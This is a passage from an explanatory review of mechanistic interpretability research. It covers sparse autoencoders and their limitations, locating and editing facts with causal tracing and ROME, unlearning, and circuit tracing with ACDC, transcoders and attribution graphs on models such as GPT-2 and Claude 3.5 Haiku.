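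Templeton and colleagues also compared the features of their smallest dictionary with the neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so the SAE wasn't merely rediscovering neurons. Randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. That comparison used the labelling tools of 2024, and Cammarata's later work suggests such tools made neurons look less readable than they are.

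Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the image network studied in 2020. The network's known curve detectors didn't cover every orientation, and an SAE found features for several of the missing ones. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger, which suggests that the double feature was a fault of the SAE. However, the penalty also affects which features an SAE learns, so this isn't conclusive.

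Gorton described the work as a very early report and did not test the claims systematically. The missing curve detectors still count against the view that researchers can simply read the neurons, since none of these detectors corresponded to a single neuron.

### What the dictionaries leave out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and the missing part may matter to the model. Bricken and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the feedforward layer's activations with the reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides, or 94.5% with a much larger dictionary of 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

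Percentages like these can make the loss seem smaller than it is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Gao and colleagues inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. An explanation based on that dictionary describes the weaker model, and may leave out what GPT-4 learned from the other 90%.

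Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear function of the original activations can predict much of the SAEs' error. The SAEs were therefore missing something systematic, so researchers could not dismiss the error as random noise.

One possibility is that the model has a huge number of rare features. Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a dictionary with 13 million features had some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also knew about individual coffee shops and street corners there. Because each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, he estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. He called the missing features a kind of dark matter. The estimate assumes that each piece of knowledge has its own feature, which nobody has shown.

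Making the dictionary larger is not a simple remedy. About 2% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary were dead, meaning they were not active on any of ten million tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead. The team expected better training to reduce the share of dead features.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs that had no good feature for refusing harmful requests when trained on ordinary text, while SAEs trained on conversations did. They had hoped such methods would reveal the basic units of a network's computation, which should not depend on the text researchers choose.

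### Different runs, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different features. Barez and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights and often found that fewer than half of the features stayed the same. Common features with clear meanings tended to recur, while rare ones varied a great deal.

This seems to conflict with an earlier result. Bricken and colleagues trained two separate language models and found the Arabic feature in both, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two versions. But they had picked features that were easy to test, and those are probably among the most stable.

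The pentagon shows how ambiguity can arise. Direction 2 lies halfway between directions 1 and 3, and adding those two gives

d₁ + d₃ = 0.62 × d₂

The same activations can therefore result from features 1 and 3 both being fully on, or from feature 2 being on at 0.62. An SAE will use feature 2, because its penalty is 0.62λ instead of 2λ. If features 1 and 3 were really on, the SAE has reconstructed the activations perfectly but identified the wrong feature.

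In theory, dictionary learning can recover the true features when they are sparse and their directions are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think large language models probably don't meet the second condition, because so many of their features are related. They recommend treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. A claim about a feature is stronger if the feature also appears in SAEs trained with other seeds and in other kinds of SAE, and if changing it has the expected effect on the model.

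### The comparisons of 2025

A feature with a clear label may still be less useful than the methods researchers already had. In 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could be used to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the new kinds. Detectors that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Training SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

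They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and this probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests. The reconstruction had evidently lost information relevant to harmful intent, so choosing better features from the same dictionary could not have fully solved the problem. The team decided to lower the priority of basic SAE research, though it still considered SAEs useful for some purposes.

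*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 classification datasets, so its results do not depend on the choice of a single task. It included situations in which readable features ought to help, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. SAEs won on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results when the researchers had to choose a method without seeing the test answers. Sharkey and colleagues mention a more impressive finding from the same line of work, a single feature that judged whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than a dataset's official labels. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal bad labels.

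Wu, Arora and colleagues tested steering as well as detection in *AxBench* (2025), using two open models, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took the concepts from published labels of SAE features. For steering, each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers. Another language model rated how well each answer included the concept, how well it followed the original instruction and how fluent it was. A zero on any of these ratings made the whole score zero, which penalized methods that turned the text into nonsense. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning the model. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and use the difference as a direction. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

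Some researchers replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. A feature's label usually describes the texts on which it is active, which may not match its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) improved steering two- to threefold by discarding features with little relevant effect on the output. This was enough to compete with methods that learn from labelled examples. The result weakens AxBench's conclusion about steering, but not its conclusion about detection. It also means people can't choose a feature for steering by its label alone.

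Another reply is that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe can't do this, because someone has to supply the labels first. In all the tests above, the researchers knew which concept they wanted, and most of the winning methods learned from examples of it. The defence is fair, but it gives up one of the original hopes for SAEs, that a single dictionary would supply reliable detectors for whatever people wanted to monitor. Astral Codex Ten describes the general mood of 2024 and 2025 as a return to confusion after the first successes.

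### Features that are not single directions

An SAE describes a layer's activity as a sum of separate directions, but several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. By 2026, researchers had found other curved arrangements. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists several, including months, colors and the position of a character in a line of text.

Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car formed a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. Moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump.

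The days of the week show why moving between activations in a straight line can fail. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line between two days that are three apart is only 0.22 from the centre. That point is not close to any day, and the model may never have produced an activation there.

These results are compatible with the idea that networks represent things linearly, if "linear" is defined loosely enough. In response to the work on days of the week, Olah proposed that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. A circle can satisfy both conditions, since each point on it defines its own direction. To help tell whether the circle is one continuous feature or seven that often occur together, he suggested looking at the points between days. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies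 between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature.

Even this looser definition does not fit every network. Participants in Conjecture's discussions had feared that a vector's meaning could change with its length. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found such vectors, though in small recurrent networks, which contain loops.

When a feature is a curve, an SAE can only represent it with many separate directions, each covering a small part. Goodfire found that a language model represents words on a curved surface, ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 labels of the SAE features that reconstruct this surface include "tokens starting with 'Mor'", "the word 'correlation'" and "human evolutionary history". It would be hard to guess from them that the surface represents rhyme. Curved features may also explain some feature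 splitting, because a larger dictionary can divide the same curve into smaller pieces.

The rhyme example is a single case, so it can't show how often this happens, and it comes from Goodfire, which is developing a competing method. Goodfire still calls SAEs valuable, particularly for breaking a model into features at scale without labels, and says researchers can reconstruct curved features from the pieces.

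### What researchers use them for in 2026

SAEs are now mainly a tool for exploration. Barez and colleagues recommend them for discovering which features a layer contains, and suggest probes or other supervised methods when the concept is known in advance. Google DeepMind has released trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, another team has released them for Llama 3.1, and anyone can look up features on the website Neuronpedia. To study how a feedforward layer computes its output, researchers more often use transcoders, related networks trained to imitate the layer.

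Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better with the same number of active features, but Barez and colleagues warn that this doesn't reliably make them better at practical tasks. Researchers have also become more careful about labels. Anthropic had Claude search 160,000 passages for the concepts behind some of Templeton and colleagues' best-known features. The search showed that the labels imperfectly described when the features were active, and that several features seemed to divide a broad topic among them. To tell whether a model is processing a certain topic, researchers may therefore need to watch a group of features.

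Some researchers now fine-tune a language model together with an SAE, pushing the dictionary's directions towards right angles with one another so that each set of activations has only one sparse description. Barez and colleagues report that this allows the features to be recovered reliably while largely preserving the model's performance. But the features describe the fine-tuned model, and the original may have worked differently.

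## Where does a network store a fact, and does knowing the place help to change it?

Given the text "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model may predict "Seattle". Only the weights stay the same across inputs, so this knowledge must be in the weights. If researchers could find the right ones, they might be able to correct an outdated fact or remove a dangerous one without retraining the model. By 2022 this looked possible, at least for single facts. Later research showed that a model's answer can be changed without finding where the fact is stored, and that changing the answer often leaves related facts as they were.

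### A feedforward layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron in a feedforward layer works like an entry in a memory. Its input weights are a key, k, which matches some pattern in the text. Its output weights are a value, v, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(kᵢ·x) vᵢ + b

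This is the usual formula for a feedforward layer, written neuron by neuron and without the biases inside the ReLU. Suppose a layer has two neurons and b is zero:

k₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (0, 3)

k₂ = (−1, 1), v₂ = (5, 0)

For x = (2, 1), the matches are 2 and −1. ReLU turns the second into 0, so the layer outputs 2 × (0, 3) = (0, 6). For x = (1, 3), the matches are 1 and 2, and the output is (0, 3) + (10, 0) = (10, 3).

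To find out what real keys match, Geva and colleagues took 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 text openings that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the openings often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

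The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a value promoted most matched the actual next word in the neuron's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. A typical text also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. So even if the layer is a memory, a fact need not be stored in a single entry. The idea that these layers are memories is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

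### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
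3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information that the model needs for the answer.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feedforward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

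Some of the influential activations came just before the prediction, as expected. Activations from before the model had processed the rest of the sentence also had a strong effect, which was unexpected. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the text.

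### How ROME writes in a new fact

If this was right, changing the weights of one such layer should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only W, the table of output weights in one feedforward layer. ROME treats the whole table as a memory. The key is now the activations of all the layer's neurons at the end of the subject's name, and the value is the layer's output.

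To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, a program first records the key, k\*, averaged over several texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for an output, v\*, that would make the model predict "Paris" while changing its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible. Finally, it changes W so that the key produces the new output:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

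The numerator of Λ is the difference between the output we want and the current output. C records which patterns of activation are common in ordinary text, so that the edit can avoid them. The change is called rank-one because it is one column multiplied by one row.

We can apply this to the two-neuron layer, where x = (2, 1) gives neuron activations (2, 0) and output (0, 6). Suppose we want (4, 6) instead. If we ignore C, the edit adds 2 to the first output weight of neuron 1, which changes v₁ from (0, 3) to (2, 3). This corrects the output for x = (2, 1), but it also changes the output for x = (1, 3) from (10, 3) to (12, 3), because that input activates neuron 1 too.

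If the second input is very common according to C, the edit also changes v₂ from (5, 0) to (4, 0). The first input then gives (4, 6) as intended, and the second gives (10, 3) again. The side effect now falls on x = (0, 1), which activates only neuron 2 and is rare according to C. That input now gives (4, 0) instead of (5, 0).

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They counted an edit as successful if the model preferred the new answer to the old one, and checked whether this also held for paraphrases. They also checked that the model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects, such as other physicists. These are their results for GPT-2 XL:

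| Method | New answer preferred | Also in paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three. Its edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. The edited model could write new text that fitted the false fact, such as a claim that Curie invented the first vaccine. Human raters found such text somewhat less fluent than text from the second kind of fine-tuning.

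### Editing works in the wrong places too

The results of tracing and editing matched when averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, got right. Tracing suggested that many of these facts were stored outside the layers people usually edited, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. ROME still changed them successfully at layer 6, its default.

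At that layer, edits tended to be slightly less successful when the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and with fine-tuning, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. They also tried tasks that should depend more on where the fact is, such as making the model less likely to give the true answer. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in any of these tasks.

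This could happen because each layer adds to what is already in the residual stream. Suppose a middle layer adds 5 to the score for "Seattle". If we edit a later layer so that it subtracts 5 from "Seattle" and adds 5 to "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", although the middle layer works as before. Hase and colleagues likewise suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. They leave this as a hypothesis, partly because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so the location of an edit ought to matter.

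A successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited place, because ROME's mathematics doesn't require it to be there. The method can treat any table of weights as a memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to several kinds of weight table in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit, and Hase and colleagues consider it a reasonable way to study where activations carry information. Their experiments covered short English statements and models of up to six billion parameters, so larger models may differ. Researchers now often skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, used ROME at a software library's default layer.

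### Recall takes several steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a fact gets from the weights to the answer. They prevented the last token of a text from attending to certain earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation (such as "is in the city of"), lowered it by 35–45% in earlier layers.

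They concluded that recall has three steps:

1. Early feedforward layers add many facts about the subject at the last token of its name. When the researchers translated this vector into words, "Iron Man" gave "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark", among others.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the end of the text.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick the right fact from the enriched subject.

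The third step accounted for about 70% of the predictions examined. The attention heads often stored links between subjects and answers in their own weights, so even this step involves more than copying.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds a further source, some attention heads that promote answers fitting the relation, whatever the subject is. After "is in the city of", for instance, such a head might promote many cities. Suppose that information about the Space Needle adds 2 to the scores for "Seattle" and "tower", while the relation adds 2 to "Seattle" and "Paris". "Seattle" then gets the highest score, 4, although neither source alone picks it out. In that case, there is no good answer to the question of which source stores the fact. Preliminary results suggested that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

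### The last layer of GPT-2 Small

A more radical claim is that some neurons that seem to store facts don't store them. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older kind of language model. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied their method to the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 Small.

Eight of the neurons came up for at least 16 of the 20 facts tested, whereas different facts should involve different neurons if the neurons stored separate facts. Switching off the top 20 neurons for each fact raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh also added up the contributions of about 3,040 of the layer's 3,072 neurons on 160 factual prompts. The right answer was among the top ten words for only 11% of the prompts. It ranked first for "300,000 km per", where few words make sense, but "Paris" ranked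 6,092nd for the capital of France.

Balogh argues that this layer mainly adjusts predictions that attention has already assembled, and calls this routing. Seven neurons roughly indicate whether an adjustment will help. When none of them is active, the layer raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.19 on average, and when all seven are active, the layer lowers that probability by 0.02. Balogh describes the routing in pseudocode with 27 named neurons, but the pseudocode summarizes patterns of activity and is not a causal program. Switching off the neuron that best indicates which path is active barely changes the model's predictions.

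This is good evidence that the method for finding knowledge neurons fails in this layer, but much weaker evidence about ROME. Balogh suggests that ROME's edits also change routing instead of stored facts, but didn't run any. ROME normally changes a middle layer, whereas Balogh studied the last layer of one small model and found no similar structure in the other eleven layers. Balogh also accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers, as in the three-step account.

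### What an edit leaves unchanged

Someone who learns that Lionel Messi has joined Inter Miami will also conclude that he plays in a different league. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes related facts like this, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of the 5,000 edits in their benchmark, RippleEdits, gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and name Carminowe when asked about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". It should still name Prince's mother and his real sister correctly.

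Three editing methods, tested on five models, did poorly on most of these criteria, though larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, which changes no weights, worked best but was still far from perfect.

Some of these tests may be hard because ROME computes its key from the subject's name. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince", so the activations that trigger the edit may never occur. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that facts are directional, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits.

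Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, which don't always match the connections people would expect. In the two-neuron layer, for example, an edit for one input also changes the output for another if both activate the same neurons, whether or not their meanings are related.

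The damage grows when researchers make many edits one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a model first slowly loses earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly stops producing coherent text, and further edits no longer work. Small side effects like those in the two-neuron layer add up, which would explain the slow decline but not the sudden collapse.

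Newer methods are designed to reduce these problems. AlphaEdit limits changes to directions that leave a chosen set of stored keys unaffected, much as the second version of our edit left (10, 3) unchanged. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads many edits over several layers, but it can work poorly when a batch contains several facts about one subject, because those facts share nearly the same key but need different values. MEMIT-Merge addresses that conflict. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites both AlphaEdit and MEMIT-Merge and shows that implied facts were still an active research problem in June 2026.

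### Changing an answer and removing a fact

Causal tracing can show that an activation carries information the model needs for a particular answer. It doesn't show which weights put the information there, since an activation in the residual stream depends on everything before it. It also doesn't show that the model has no other copy of the information, or that the same place is the best one to edit. These gaps may not matter much to someone who only wants a different answer.

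They matter more for someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge. In the example with two layers, the model outputs "Paris", but the middle layer still adds 5 to "Seattle", so undoing the later change would restore the old answer. Barez and colleagues warn of a similar problem with unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop showing certain knowledge. The training may suppress the behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. A test of removal therefore has to include both direct questions and attempts to recover the knowledge, for example by further training.

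A deliberate edit is easier to locate than a fact learned in ordinary training. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's edits to identify the edited layer. An ordinary fact has no such signature because the network learns it in many small steps, together with everything else.

Some researchers therefore act before or during training. Deep Ignorance filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues report that these models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge and that it was hard to add later by fine-tuning. Filtering has side effects too. In one study, deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorize more of other people's.

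Gradient routing lets developers choose in advance where a network will store knowledge. During training, examples of a chosen topic can change only certain weights, so developers can later switch off that part of the network. The location is useful because the developers chose it, whereas ROME's users have to work with wherever ordinary training put the fact. Another option is to split the trained weights into separate components and edit those.

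## Can a computation be traced through a large network?

A network recalls a fact in several steps across different layers, and a full account of a prediction would include each step and the earlier steps it depends on. In 2022, researchers could find these steps only by hand, for one narrow task at a time in a small model, and they mostly left out the feedforward layers because nobody could interpret them. By 2025, they could partially map how a commercial model produced one output, though this gave them a satisfying explanation only about a quarter of the time.

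### A circuit found by hand

The best-known circuit of that period completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, scores the indirect object above the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it does this.

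They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to certain later components. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repeated name. If replacing a head's direct contribution to the output narrowed the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John", they counted the head as part of the mechanism and looked for the heads that influenced it. This led to an algorithm with three main steps:

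1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group lowers the score of the right answer, which may limit the loss from confident mistakes. Another group acts as a backup for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over.

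When the researchers replaced all the heads outside the circuit with their average activations, 87% of the gap remained. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model behaved alike when the removed heads were random or made up a whole group, but a search for the most damaging combinations found cases where the two differed by as much as 87% of the original gap. The circuit can therefore do most of the task without containing everything the model uses for it.

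The explanation did predict a mistake. If the model selects the name that occurs only once, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

They did not study the feedforward layers in any detail. Removing any single one other than the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

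Researchers still use this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the model gets some sentences wrong, and there is a known circuit to compare with. The task is less suitable for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that seems to rediscover the circuit may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists published head numbers.

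### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that most circuit studies followed. Researchers chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided which components to consider, and ran patching experiments until only the necessary connections were left. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step.

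ACDC starts at the output and works towards the input. For each connection, it replaces the value passing along it with the value from a different input, such as a sentence with other names. It then measures D, the distance between the predictions of the full model and those of the reduced one, and deletes the connection if

D without the connection − D with it < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Suppose τ is 0.02 and D is currently 0.10. If deleting a connection raises D to 0.11, it stays deleted. If D rises to 0.15, the algorithm puts the connection back.

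One test used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The results depended heavily on the threshold, the replacement inputs and the measure of success. When success in the indirect-object task was measured by the gap between the two names' scores, ACDC missed the heads that lower the right answer's score. Deleting such a head widens the gap, so the algorithm discards it. Conmy and colleagues also note that their reference circuits may contain mistakes, since people had found them by hand.

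ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every connection. Attribution patching takes less time by estimating the effects of patches from gradients. Neither method shows what the components it finds do, so if a whole feedforward layer turns out to matter, someone still has to work out what it computes.

### Imitating a feedforward layer

SAEs can split a layer's activations into features, but they don't show how a feedforward layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder is a small network trained to imitate that step. It receives the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y:

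a = ReLU(W_e x)

ŷ = W_d a

These formulas, which leave out the biases, are the same as an SAE's, except that an SAE predicts its own input. As with an SAE, training minimizes the squared error, ‖y − ŷ‖², plus a sparsity penalty. Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another back to it, so researchers can follow an effect from one feature to the next without going through the original layer's neurons.

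In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that feedforward layer and all later ones. The prediction for the third layer, for example, is

ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

where a₁ holds the features that read from layer 1, and so on. Training minimizes the errors of all the layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used this design at Anthropic because several layers in a row often strengthen the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer.

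The shorter, cross-layer version is easier to read but can misrepresent the original model. In the same example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the model works that way, the cross-layer version leaves this out.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoders for the two models had an average of 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively. When the transcoder replaced all the feedforward layers in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because they included only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the transcoder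 changed the most likely token too often to simply stand in for the original layers.

### How to compute an attribution graph

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute with three things recorded from the original model's run:

- **Attention patterns:** the proportions in which each head mixes information from different positions. The substitute keeps these fixed.
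- **Normalization factors:** the numbers that the model divides by when it rescales the residual stream. The substitute keeps these fixed too.
- **Errors:** the difference between each feedforward layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The substitute adds this difference back in.

The corrected substitute is built to have exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

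An attribution graph shows how the corrected substitute computes its output from the prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. An error node stands for the part of a layer's output that the features don't capture. It can affect later features, but it has no incoming connections because the method can't be used to trace what produced it.

With attention and normalization fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is linear. The strength of the connection (edge) from feature s to feature t is

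edge = a_s × w

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w measures how strongly the direction s writes matches the direction t reads, summed over all direct routes between them. A route can stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads.

For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and writes the vector (1, 0) per unit of activation at the word "Dallas". A later "Texas" feature at the end of the prompt reads the direction (3, 1). The single attention head connecting the two positions gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.5 and copies the vector otherwise unchanged, so (0.5, 0) arrives. Its overlap with (3, 1) is 1.5, and the edge is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If another feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total input to the "Texas" feature is 3.5.

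Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A program removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles.

In the 18-layer model, the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of several sports, while the other runs from "Michael Jordan" and raises the score of basketball. Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the features on the other path. This resembles the earlier finding that a model can add up separate clues to recall a fact.

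### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized a link between the two cities, or it might first identify the state as Texas.

The graph showed both an indirect and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". On the indirect path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

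Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the answer changed to California's capital.

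### Planning a rhyme

They also asked whether the model chooses a rhyming word in advance or looks for one only when it reaches the end of the line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line.

Suppressing both words there and adding a feature for "green" changed the likely last word. The same change at any other position had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like", and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to use different words leading up to "habit".

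Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. In a poem about rain, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green". This shows that such features can determine how a line ends, but not that the model always plans. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model had not planned or the transcoder had failed to capture the features.

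### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published a selection of these successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

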